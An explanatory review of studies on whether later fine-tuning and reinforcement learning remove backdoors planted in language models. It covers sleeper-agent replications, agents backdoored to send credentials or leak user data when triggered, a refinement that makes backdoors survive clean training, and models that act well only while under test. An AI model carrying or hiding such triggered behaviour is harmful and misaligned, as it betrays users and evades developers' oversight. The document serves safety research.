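# How the insertion method affects whether later training removes a backdoor from a language model

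## What a planted backdoor is and how its survival is measured

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular feature. Researchers call the feature the trigger and the behaviour the payload. As a harmless example, someone could train a chat model to ignore the question and repeat a fixed phrase whenever a message starts with a certain tag. The model answers normally without the tag, so a user who doesn't know about the tag has no reason to suspect anything.

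The payload can be subtler than a repeated phrase. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tunes small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. When a certain two-word phrase precedes the question, the same model agrees with the user's wrong answer, for example that Quito is the capital of Peru. Triggers vary as well. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, list single odd words, long text templates, themes and cues in another language, and treat a trigger as a class of conditions rather than one string.

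Few people use a model exactly as its maker left it. They fine-tune it for a task, give it safety training or run reinforcement learning on it, and each round changes the weights that produce a backdoor's hidden behaviour. Whether the backdoor survives, and whether that depends on how it was inserted, matters to both developers and safety researchers, though the two groups would mostly prefer opposite answers.

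Developers want any backdoor in their models removed. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the example of Composer 2, a coding model from the company Cursor. Cursor started from the weights of another company's model, Kimi K2.5, and added more pretraining, a short round of fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning. Cursor controls this later training but not how Kimi K2.5 was trained. If ordinary training reliably removed backdoors, a developer in that position could worry much less about where the weights came from.

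Safety researchers plant backdoors to create model organisms, which are models deliberately given an unwanted behaviour in order to study it. The planted behaviour stands in for behaviour that might one day arise by itself, such as acting well only while under test. In episode *39* of the podcast AXRP (2024), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger described building a model organism, then testing on it the interventions that people might really try, to see how well they work. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, the 2024 study he was describing, reported that standard safety training could leave a planted backdoor in place.

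But such a test is useful only if the planted behaviour is about as hard to remove as the natural behaviour it stands in for, and nobody knows how hard that would be. If nearly any extra training would remove the planted behaviour, then removing it is no evidence for a new technique. If the planting made the behaviour unnaturally hard to remove, a technique that failed may still work on the natural version.

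### The stages of training, and where a backdoor gets in

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Some developers then add midtraining, which continues this training on documents they have selected. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to reproduce example responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of responses, making the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the attempts that score well more likely.

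In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program such as a test suite checks the answer and sets the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that scores several of the model's attempts at the same task against one another. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran nearly the whole training sequence themselves to build agents that operate a command line. They pretrained on 100 billion tokens, then used SFT, DPO and GRPO on shell tasks that a program could check.

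Poisoned pretraining data comes in at the very start. Somebody slips documents into the corpus in which the trigger and the payload occur together, and the signal to the model is a document to predict. The quantity that training pushes down is

loss = −Σ log P(token | all the tokens before it)

with the sum running over every token in the document. There is no separate question and no marked answer, only text.

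Synthetic document fine-tuning gives the same kind of signal later on. A researcher generates documents that state facts or describe a behaviour, then trains the model on them. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the documents covered 11 key facts about a fictional setting, with 75 types of document for each fact and several documents for each idea. The model was then trained on all of them in one pass of next-token prediction. Midtraining is hard to distinguish from this method. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) calls its own midtraining mechanically equivalent to synthetic document fine-tuning, and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the purpose as shaping a model's knowledge, values or personas, which later fine-tuning draws out. The two terms reflect differences in timing and aim more than in how the model is trained.

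SFT plants a backdoor by training the model to copy examples that pair triggered inputs with the payload and ordinary inputs with ordinary answers. The loss has the same form as before but is summed only over the response tokens, so the model learns to write the response rather than predict the user's input.

Chain-of-thought distillation is a variant of SFT in which researchers have a model write out its reasoning before each response, delete the reasoning, and train on the responses alone. It is not obvious why this would affect whether a backdoor survives later training, and experiments on it have produced conflicting results.

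*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) distinguishes SFT, which fits the target response directly, from DPO, a form of preference training that raises the likelihood of one response relative to another. Reinforcement learning provides even less information about the target response because it only scores what the model has already produced, so a payload that never appears among the model's attempts can't be rewarded.

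Direct weight editing uses none of these signals during insertion. Someone with access to the weights calculates a change to particular matrices and applies it. They can do this at any point once the weights exist.

"Later training" means any training after the insertion, whether or not anyone intends it to remove the backdoor, so the amount depends on when the backdoor is inserted. A backdoor from the pretraining corpus goes through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, while one inserted through the DPO data may go through only a short reinforcement learning run. Comparing their survival without accounting for this difference would mix up the effect of the insertion method with the effect of the amount of later training.

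LoRA cuts across all the routes that involve training. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W frozen and trains a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + BA

The rank is the dimension that B and A share. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 64 means training about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or roughly 3%. People use LoRA both to plant behaviours and to train over them afterwards. Wang and colleagues note that scaling down the addition moves the model back towards its original state.

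### Counting what survives

Most of the experiments rest on a few ratios. Write M for the model, x for an ordinary input, x + t for the same input with the trigger in it, and p for the payload. Zhan and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) and the false triggering rate (FTR) in essentially this way:

ASR(M) = E[ 1{ M(x + t) = p } ]

FTR(M) = E[ 1{ M(x) = p } ]

The part in braces counts as 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false, and E takes the average over inputs. ASR is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload, and FTR is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it anyway. Both are necessary because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a high ASR may only mean that the model has learned to give the target output all the time, which would not be a backdoor.

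Retention compares two moments in the life of the same model:

Retention = ASR after later training / ASR before later training

For example, Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a coding model with 7 billion parameters, and its ASR was 100%. After a round of fine-tuning on harmless coding tasks, the ASR was 20%, so retention was 20/100, or 0.20. This estimate isn't precise to two decimal places, because the test used 100 triggered prompts with one continuation each, and 20 hits out of 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 29%. The ASR also rose and fell during the fine-tuning, so retention depends somewhat on when training stops.

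Retention is misleading when the behaviour is barely visible at the start, as is normal with poisoned pretraining data. Hu and colleagues found a low ASR straight after pretraining, which they attributed to the model not having learned the chat format yet. The backdoor appeared once SFT had taught it the format. In their 4-billion-parameter model, with the more effective of two triggers, the ASR was 92.0% after SFT and 92.7% at the end of all training. If the ASR after pretraining had been 1%, retention over the whole pipeline would be about 93. If it had been 0.1%, retention would be 927 for the same finished agent. Measured from the end of SFT, retention is 1.01. All three figures are calculated correctly, but only the last is useful, and it doesn't measure the effect of SFT itself. In such cases the number to report is the ASR at the end of training.

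One problem with ASR is that it depends on how many attempts the model gets per prompt. Zhan and colleagues gave it one. Hu and colleagues gave it 32 and counted a success if any attempt contained the payload, reasoning that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is a reasonable measure, but it isn't equivalent to ASR with one attempt. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of producing the payload, the ASR would be 5% with one attempt and 81% with 32. The 20% and 92.7% above therefore can't be compared directly to rank insertion methods.

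The other problem is deciding what counts as the payload. A LessWrong post, *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, re-scored two techniques that alter a model's internal activations to switch off a backdoor. Neither technique is later training, but the scoring problem applies to later training too. The payload was a fixed refusal sentence. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, one technique seemed to work 95% of the time because the exact sentence had nearly vanished, but the model often gave the same refusal with a word or two changed. When the test was whether the model gave good answers again, the improvement was 46%.

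### Removal, suppression and damage

If the attack success rate falls to zero and the outputs contain no near-copies of the payload, the backdoor may be gone, or it may still be in the weights but masked. The convention is to call a backdoor removed if it stays away under further unrelated training, and suppressed if it comes back.

To test whether a backdoor has been removed or only suppressed, researchers can train the model further on data unrelated to the trigger or the payload, then measure the ASR again. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, which used Llama models to replicate the 2024 study, reports a case of suppression: training a model to talk like a pirate stopped the payload, and training it to talk normally again brought it back. If the backdoor returns, it was only suppressed, but its failure to return doesn't prove that it was removed, because another kind of training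 might have revived it.

The third way to reach zero is to damage the model, because a model that can no longer write a coherent sentence cannot produce the payload either. Capability benchmarks can detect this damage. The Llama replication used MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following precise instructions) and Math-500 (mathematics), and did not count a backdoor as removed if the scores fell substantially. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning on harmless data can also erase a trained behaviour while leaving capability intact, in which case damage does not explain the loss.

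Planting the behaviour can also damage the model before any later training begins. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested a range of published model organisms and found that most did well on MMLU but followed instructions considerably worse than the models they came from. One used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the title suggests. A developer of that last model replied that the team had trained it in a format without reasoning, which probably explains the drop. Another commenter pointed out that a model trained to be relentlessly poetic ought to do worse at following precise instructions. Both objections seem fair, but Wang and colleagues found something similar with a tighter comparison. Two of their models showed the planted behaviour equally often, at about 71%, but one chatted normally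 while the other got stuck repeating itself. Measuring only the behaviour rate would have missed this difference. A survival experiment therefore needs benchmark scores from before the insertion, before the later training, and after it. Otherwise, researchers may blame the later training for harm that the insertion did.

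## Supervised fine-tuning on triggered examples: the coding-agent experiments

Zhan and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to plant backdoors in three models, including the coding model whose attack success rate fell from 100% to 20%. They then trained each model as an unsuspecting developer would. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect, and the reinforcement learning that followed removed almost nothing more.

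### Three coding models, before and after clean training

The experiments used Qwen models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Each model worked as an agent that read a description of a software problem, then ran commands, looked at their output and edited files until it had a fix. The trigger was a particular comment in the code the agent was reading. The payload was a command that sent a file of credentials to an outside server.

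Zhan and colleagues built the insertion data from 2,345 pairs of examples. In each pair, one example had the trigger in the context and the payload as the agent's next response, while the other had the same context without the trigger and the agent carried on with its work. The clean examples taught the model to produce the payload only when the trigger was present. After 1,000 updates to all the weights, all three models had an ASR of 100%.

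The clean training had two stages. The first was 3,000 SFT updates on 5,000 trajectories (records of an agent working through a task), or nearly five passes through the data. The second was 150 steps of GRPO, in which the model made four attempts at each task. An attempt received full reward if it solved the problem, partial reward if its patch resembled the correct one, and no reward if it produced no patch. The trigger appeared in neither stage, and no task from the insertion data appeared in the clean SFT data.

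In the main test, the trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's work. In a second test, it appeared at the earliest possible point, so that the agent had almost no history.

| Model | ASR after insertion | After clean SFT | After GRPO | Early trigger, after SFT | Early trigger, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

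The 7B model kept the most of its backdoor in the main test but almost none when the trigger came early, so even the ranking of the three models depends on where the trigger is placed. The 30B model's increase from 6% to 12% is the only sign in this table that GRPO might strengthen a backdoor. That is a difference of six prompts out of 100, and Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved how such increases happen and whether they can be reproduced.

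Another 3,100 updates of clean SFT on the same data lowered the 7B model's ASR slightly, from 20% to 17%. From a checkpoint near the end of that run, 800 more updates on the same data left the ASR at 16%, while 3,100 updates on trajectories the model hadn't seen before lowered it to 2%. New data looks much more effective than repetition, but the new trajectories were also failed attempts instead of successful ones, and the run on them was longer. The comparison also doesn't establish that the model kept its coding ability.

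In an earlier experiment, described in the appendix, Zhan and colleagues divided the same kind of data differently, allowing some overlap between the sets for insertion, clean training and testing. With the same procedures and optimiser settings, the ASR after clean SFT was 40% in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment. Changing only the data therefore changed the ASR by a factor of two in the 7B model and about six in the 3B model. A difference between two insertion methods would have to be larger than that before anyone could confidently attribute it to the method.

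Results on the early-trigger test changed even more. On the earlier split, the 7B model's ASR rose from 51% after SFT to 70% during GRPO. A 19-point increase is hard to attribute to the choice of prompts, though it comes from one training run.

Insertion also made the 30B model worse at coding. Before insertion, it solved 101 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software issues. Afterwards it solved 20, and it didn't recover with clean training, solving 16 after SFT and 14 after GRPO. The 30B results therefore come from a model that had already lost four-fifths of its measured ability. The two smaller models solved no problems before insertion, but afterwards the 3B model solved 8 and the 7B model solved 13, presumably because the insertion data also taught them how to operate as agents.

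The 7B model went from 20 solved problems to 27 during GRPO, while the 3B model stayed at 20 and the 30B model got slightly worse. So the backdoors in the 3B and 30B models survived a round of reinforcement learning that hadn't visibly improved those models at the task being trained.

### What one clean update does to the backdoor

Zhan and colleagues use a first-order approximation to explain why clean SFT can weaken a backdoor even though the trigger never appears in the data. The approximation treats the loss as changing linearly over one small update.

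Let θ stand for all the weights of the model just after insertion. The backdoor loss is low when the model gives the payload a high probability in the presence of the trigger:

L_bd(θ) = −E[ log P(payload | input with trigger) ]

Let L_cl be the ordinary SFT loss on the developer's clean data. Each loss has a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Call the two gradients G_bd and G_cl. A clean update with learning rate η moves the weights against the clean gradient:

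θ' = θ − η G_cl

For any small change Δ in the weights, the backdoor loss changes by about the inner product of its own gradient with Δ (multiply the matching entries and add them up):

L_bd(θ + Δ) ≈ L_bd(θ) + G_bd · Δ

Substituting Δ = −η G_cl gives the result:

L_bd(θ') ≈ L_bd(θ) − η (G_bd · G_cl)

The backdoor and the coding skill use the same weights, so an update meant for one generally affects the other. If the inner product of the clean-loss and backdoor-loss gradients is negative, the clean update raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, the update strengthens the backdoor, even though the developer trained only on harmless code.

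Zhan and colleagues define two quantities from this. Strength measures how low the backdoor loss is at the start, with a tiny constant ε to avoid taking the logarithm of zero:

S = −log( L_bd + ε )

Gradient compatibility is the part of the clean gradient that lies along the direction of the backdoor gradient:

C = (G_bd · G_cl) / ‖G_bd‖

where ‖G_bd‖ is the length of the backdoor gradient. The change in backdoor loss from one update is then about −η‖G_bd‖C.

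A toy model has two weights, a backdoor loss of 0.05 (a payload probability of about 95%), a backdoor gradient G_bd = (3, 4) of length 5, and a learning rate of 0.01. If the clean gradient is (2, −2), the inner product is 3 × 2 + 4 × (−2) = −2 and C is −0.4. One update raises the backdoor loss by 0.02, to 0.07, and the payload probability falls to about 93%. If the clean gradient were (2, −1), the inner product would be +2, the loss would fall to 0.03 and the probability would rise to 97%. If it were (4, −3), the inner product would be zero and the update would not affect the backdoor to first order.

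Strength can distinguish between backdoors that have the same ASR. When the test always takes the model's most likely output, payload probabilities of 95% and 99.99% can both give an ASR of 100%, but the second backdoor can weaken much more before it starts to fail. All three models above started at an ASR of 100%, with strengths of 9.5 (3B), 10.9 (7B) and 10.0 (30B). Their compatibilities, which Zhan and colleagues measured on a separate set of clean trajectories, were −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135, respectively. Negative values predict erosion, and the backdoors did erode. The 7B model had the strongest backdoor and the least negative compatibility, and it kept the most of its backdoor in the main test. With only three models, which also differ in size, that could easily be a coincidence.

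The diagnostic sweep is a better test. Zhan and colleagues made variants of one backdoored model with different strengths and compatibilities, then ran the same clean SFT on each variant at least twice. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the attack success rate (ASR) after clean SFT was 23% for the weakest backdoors and up to 95% for the strongest. Among variants of similar strength, the ASR generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step.

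This is decent evidence that both strength and compatibility matter, though Zhan and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The equation describes one update, and the gradients change direction over 3,000 updates, so it can't predict the whole course of training. It also doesn't predict the effect of reinforcement learning. Because strength and compatibility depend on the same weights, the sweep could only separate them approximately, and how much each contributes alone remains open. The sweep also used the earlier data split, in which backdoors generally survived better, and all the experiments used one kind of agent and one payload.

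Zhan and colleagues also found that someone who controls a model before its release can refine a planted backdoor to better survive later training. This refinement raised the 7B model's ASR after clean SFT from 20% to 74%.

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Training on clean data then ends at the same point wherever it starts, so the backdoor can't survive. The theorem doesn't apply to large language models, because their loss doesn't have this shape. Many settings of the weights can fit the clean data about equally well, including some that keep the backdoor, so even long fine-tuning isn't guaranteed to remove it.

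### Other fine-tuning runs

The same type of later training can leave a backdoor nearly intact. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) used SFT to plant backdoors that made agents leak user information when they encountered the trigger, then fine-tuned the agents on clean data. On τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests with tools, the ASR stayed above 90% after as many as 5,000 clean examples. On WebArena, where agents navigate websites, it stayed at 100%.

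The clean training was much gentler than in the coding-agent experiment, which could explain why this result appears to contradict that one. For full fine-tuning on τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001, a tenth of the rate they had used for insertion. Two passes through 5,000 examples in batches of 32 gave roughly 310 updates. Zhan and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times as high for 3,000 updates. Because the first-order equation includes the learning rate, it predicts less erosion per update at the lower rate for any backdoor.

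This explanation fits the WebArena result less well. The backdoor survived completely there, even though the learning rates were 10 to 20 times higher than on τ-Bench and the clean data came from the poisoned dataset, with the poisoned examples removed. Training was still gentler than in the coding-agent experiment, but the learning rate may not be the only reason for the difference.

Whether a backdoor survives also depends on the content of the later training data. In 115 experiments, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted one backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model by SFT and then fine-tuned in a second with a different trigger and payload. The second round of training never included the original trigger. The second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the first survived fully or partly, or its trigger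 began to set off the second payload. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original backdoor never survived intact.

Huang and colleagues next trained the second backdoor away, which usually disabled the first one too, leaving its ASR below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. However, they found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate layers of one treated model that behaved normally, so the training may only have suppressed the backdoor rather than removed it. The method also differs from the clean training that an unsuspecting developer would do, because the defender deliberately teaches the model a new trigger and then trains it away. Still, the result shows that training on something other than the original trigger can disable a backdoor far more often than the τ-Bench runs would suggest.

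### Reinforcement learning in three studies

Results from clean reinforcement learning are more consistent. Boisvert and colleagues trained a backdoored 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO on 200 τ-Bench tasks without the trigger, rewarding it only for completing the task. After three passes, the agent's task completion rate had risen by about 10 percentage points, and the attack success rate had gone from 99.7% to 99.6%.

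Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, found the same in coding agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor by SFT using LoRA, with a payload that ran alongside the user's task. Planting the backdoor made the agents worse at coding, but a short round of GRPO recovered some or all of the loss, depending on the model and benchmark. They tested the agents on five software repositories not used in training, with 20 runs on each.

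| Study and model | GRPO training | ASR before → after | Tasks before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, 3B | 150 steps | 8% → 7% | 6.7% → 6.7% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7B | 150 steps | 20% → 20% | 6.7% → 9.0% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 30B | 150 steps | 7% → 8% | 5.3% → 4.7% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, 7B | 3 passes over 200 tasks | 99.7% → 99.6% | 35.4% → 45.3% |
| Syros and colleagues, 4B | 12 steps | 94.8% → 96.2% | 24.1% → 35.6% |
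| Syros and colleagues, 9B | 22 steps | 84.1% → 83.8% | 35.8% → 36.5% |

The last column uses a different benchmark for each study, so only changes within a row are meaningful. For Syros and colleagues, it gives the average reward on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks.

The most informative rows are the 7B agent on τ-Bench and the 4B coding agent. In both, GRPO started from a backdoor at nearly full strength and clearly changed the agent's task performance, but left the ASR unchanged. The rows from Zhan and colleagues are harder to interpret because GRPO started from what remained of the backdoor after 3,000 updates of clean SFT. By then, SFT had almost stopped lowering the ASR. Another 3,100 updates lowered it by only three points in the 7B model, so it is less striking that the ASR stayed flat during GRPO.

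The *Kerkoporta* runs also have weaknesses. They were very short, with eight tasks per step. The reinforcement learning was part of the attack, meant to hide the damage from insertion rather than to resemble how a developer would train a downloaded model. Syros and colleagues mention that an attacker could adjust the reward with the backdoor in mind. Their listed settings include no such adjustment, but if they made one, this wasn't clean training.

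### Why reinforcement learning might leave the backdoor alone

One explanation starts from what GRPO actually trains on. Leaving out some details that keep the updates stable, the loss is

L_RL = −E[ A × log P(attempt | task) ]

The advantage A of an attempt is its reward minus the average reward for the group of attempts at that task, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four attempts earn 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, the average is 0.35, so training makes the first attempt more likely and the other three less likely.

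This formula depends only on the training tasks and the model's own attempts at them. The tasks don't contain the trigger, and a well-made backdoor doesn't show its payload without it. Zhan and colleagues saw no false triggering on 100 clean prompts at any point they checked during GRPO. The payload therefore never appears in the attempts, so training never penalises it. Boisvert and colleagues explain their result in a similar way, but add that an agent can leak the data and still finish the task, in which case a reward for finishing doesn't discourage the leak. Their experiment doesn't test this additional explanation, because no training task contained the trigger.

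But the absence of the trigger can't be the whole explanation, because clean SFT data doesn't contain the trigger either, and training on it cut the coding models' backdoor rate from 100% to 20% or lower. If the backdoor survives GRPO but not SFT, the two methods' updates must differ in size or direction.

Research on forgetting offers a reason why they might. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, sometimes with SFT and sometimes with GRPO. At equal performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept much more of their earlier ability on unrelated benchmarks. Models forgot more the further their outputs on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. Reinforcement learning reweights answers the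 model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model, whereas SFT trains the model towards answers somebody else wrote, which may be far from its own.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but explains it differently. It attributes the difference to the form of the reinforcement learning objective, which can move probability to one new kind of answer without changing the others, provided the model starts with several kinds. Under either explanation, a backdoor could be another earlier behaviour that reinforcement learning preserves. Neither explanation was developed for backdoors, and Shenfeld and colleagues tracked ordinary abilities, such as general knowledge and writing code.

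Another possibility is that GRPO left the backdoor in place simply because it barely changed the weights. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, GRPO used a hundredth of SFT's learning rate and a twentieth as many steps. On τ-Bench, where Boisvert and colleagues also kept the learning rate for clean SFT very low, SFT left the backdoor in place too.

All of these explanations remain untested for backdoors. Separating them would require running SFT and GRPO from the same backdoored model and comparing the ASR at points where both had moved the model equally far from its starting point. Another useful experiment would be SFT on the model's own successful attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues did something close to this for ordinary abilities. They fine-tuned a model on the outputs of one trained by reinforcement learning, and the fine-tuned model forgot no more than the one trained by reinforcement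 learning. If a backdoor also survived that kind of SFT, the source of the training data would matter more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning. None of the three studies in the table made either comparison.

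## Distilled chain-of-thought reasoning: a 2024 claim and its 2026 replication

Anthropic's 2024 study *Sleeper Agents* reported the first of the conflicting results on chain-of-thought distillation, or SFT on responses whose reasoning researchers have deleted. According to *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, the study found that reinforcement learning, SFT on helpful answers and adversarial training all failed to remove its backdoors. It also found that backdoors planted with distilled reasoning survived safety training better than those planted without it.

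If that is right, two backdoors with the same trigger and payload can differ in durability because of text that no longer appears in the training data. The replication tested this on two open models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, using SFT as the later training. In both models, the backdoor survived better without distillation, the opposite of the 2024 claim.

### How the replication planted and tested its backdoors

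The trigger was a short tag at the start of the user's message, and the payload was a hostile sentence repeated in place of an answer. Each question in the data appeared in two training examples, once untagged with an ordinary answer and once tagged with the hostile sentence. A program repeated that sentence a random number of times between 30 and 100.

For the distilled models, the team had Llama-3.3-70B write its reasoning in a scratchpad before each ordinary answer. They then deleted the scratchpads and threw out any response that lacked one or contained the hostile sentence. For the undistilled models, they generated the ordinary answers with a basic system prompt.

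Distillation therefore changed only the ordinary half of the data. The same program produced the payload with or without distillation, and no reasoning preceded it, so the replication is a narrower test than its subject suggests. It shows what happens when a reasoning model writes the ordinary answers, but none of its models learned from responses in which reasoning about the trigger led to the payload.

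The team planted each backdoor by full fine-tuning, and every model started with an attack success rate of 100%. They then tried two removal treatments, usually by training a rank-64 LoRA on top. Both used questions from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions. Ordinary helpful SFT trained the model on answers written by Qwen-30B-A3B, a model from a different family. Pirate training used answers from a Qwen model instructed to talk like a pirate.

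| Model | Insertion data | Optimiser | Training tokens | Backdoor after ordinary helpful SFT | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Distilled | Adam | 136M | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | Undistilled | Adam | 181M | Survived | Gone |
| 70B | Distilled | SOAP | 136M | Survived | Gone |
| 8B | Distilled | Adam | 127M | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8B | Undistilled | Adam | 37M | Survived | Survived |

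"Gone" here means only that the model stopped producing the payload. "Survived" means that the treatment couldn't stop the payload without substantially reducing the model's capability. Each row is a single trained model, so the table doesn't show whether the outcome would be the same if the team planted the backdoor again.

### Was distillation responsible?

At each size, the distilled and undistilled models responded differently to one treatment. In the 70B models trained with Adam, ordinary helpful SFT mostly stopped the payload in the distilled model but failed on the undistilled one. In the 8B models, the treatment was pirate training. The undistilled backdoor lasted better both times, but distillation wasn't the only difference between the models.

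The distilled and undistilled models also differed in how much insertion training they received. The undistilled 70B model was trained on a third more tokens than the distilled one, with 3,641 updates against 2,940. The team found that more insertion training generally made the 70B backdoors more robust, so this difference could explain the 70B result. It can't easily explain the 8B result, where the undistilled model kept its backdoor despite training on less than a third as many tokens as the distilled one, with 778 updates against 2,780.

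The removal settings don't explain the 8B result either. The team trained both 8B models with LoRA at the same learning rate and batch size. They also tried full fine-tuning on the undistilled model, but that failed to remove the backdoor too. When they raised the learning rate for full fine-tuning, ordinary helpful SFT still had no effect, while pirate training cut the ASR to around 50% but lowered Math-500 performance by more than 20%.

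A more serious problem is that the ordinary answers differed in length. Dividing tokens by training examples gives about 289 tokens per example for the distilled 70B model and 385 for the undistilled one. For the 8B models, the figures are 286 and 370. The payload responses had the same average length throughout, so the ordinary answers must have been roughly 170 to 190 tokens longer without distillation. Because they were longer at both model sizes, answer length could explain the result just as well as the deleted reasoning. Repeating the comparison with ordinary answers of equal length would show which explanation is right.

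The 2024 comparison had a similar weakness in the other half of its data. Evan Hubinger has said that the distilled responses in that study were longer and used the hostile sentence more often, and that the team didn't know which differences mattered. Training on more copies of that sentence may have made the distilled backdoors last longer, even if the reasoning had no effect. The replication used the same range of repetitions for every model, which removed this advantage and may be enough to explain its different result.

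The 2024 comparison also covers only the backdoor that produces the hostile sentence. Anthropic planted another backdoor that made models write vulnerable code, but that experiment included no model trained without reasoning for comparison.

Another difference is that Anthropic used Claude models trained only to be helpful, while the Llama models already had safety training. A hostile payload conflicts with safety training, which might have made the backdoor easier to remove from the Llama models. However, the replication team say they got similar results in Llama-3.1-8B with payloads that weren't hostile, which counts against this explanation. They also couldn't tell from the 2024 paper which optimiser Anthropic had used.

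The same team later planted a wider range of backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B and again found that distillation made them less robust. The result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, at least for this model. But the cause is still unknown, and the evidence that distillation didn't make backdoors more robust is much stronger than the evidence that it makes them less robust.

I would not rely on the table's apparent finding that backdoors last longer in the smaller model, since the two sizes faced different removal settings and other evidence suggests the opposite. The team also tried ordinary helpful SFT on three backdoored models that other people had trained, and it stopped the payload in all three with little loss of capability. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two earlier results in which smaller models forgot their backdoors under training that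 didn't target them. In a later sweep of Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the replication team found that larger models mostly kept their backdoors slightly better at one learning rate, and that size made no difference at a higher one.

### Why deleted reasoning might matter at all

Anthropic's team offered two conjectures in 2024. One was that, while the reasoning is still visible, the model's written statement of whether the trigger is present could act as a second trigger. The team acknowledged that this can't explain why the advantage would remain after the reasoning is deleted.

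Their other conjecture is that assigning credit may be difficult when a model reasons its way to an answer, because training has to work back through the reasoning to find which parts of the model were responsible. A distilled model might have learned to do the same reasoning internally, so its behaviour would be just as hard to trace and change.

One objection to the conjecture is that this payload doesn't need any reasoning. The model only has to notice a tag and repeat a sentence, which even a small model can learn to do in one step, so there is no reason to expect training to produce an internal chain of thought. The objection would be weaker for backdoors that require the model to work out what to do, so the conjecture could still hold for those.

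A toy experiment in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, by Anton de la Fuente and Arthur Conmy, shows that a stated reason can greatly change what a model learns from the same examples. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 150 simple maths problems whose solutions put the final answer in a box. They then asked it about other topics, such as gifts and technical help, and counted how often it boxed the answer.

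| Sentence at the start of each training answer | Boxed answers to non-maths questions |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| A remark about putting full effort into every question | 44.5% |
| A remark that the question comes from a larger set | 62.5% |

The model trained without the sentence boxed its answers mainly in maths, while the one trained with it boxed nearly everything. This was still true when the training loss excluded the boxed answer, so the model didn't need direct training on the box.

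But the two neutral remarks recovered much of the effect without mentioning boxing. Other filler sentences gave between 21.5% and 24.7%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this, though they suspect that the remark about a larger set makes any question look like an exercise that calls for an answer in a fixed format. The content of the reason clearly adds to the effect, since no filler came close to 94.5%, but adding almost any sentence also had some effect.

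This is weak evidence about distilled backdoors. The boxing model can still write the reason before it answers, and de la Fuente and Conmy think it then tends to act consistently with what it just wrote. A distilled model learns from responses without the reasoning, so it has no written reason to follow. The experiment also measured whether a habit spreads to new topics, not whether it survives further training. A habit could spread widely and still disappear after a few hundred updates.

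### What pirate training does to a backdoor

Surprisingly, training a model to talk like a pirate removes the backdoor more effectively than training it to be helpful. The replication team's explanation is that the model learns to answer every message like a pirate, including messages that contain the trigger, so the pirate answer replaces the payload.

Ordinary helpful SFT gives the model much less to learn. A well-made backdoored model already answers untagged questions helpfully, so the training can succeed by adjusting those answers slightly, without changing the response to the tag. This contrast is plausible, but the team didn't test it directly. Their later experiments with 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B confirmed that pirate training is considerably more effective than training on ordinary answers.

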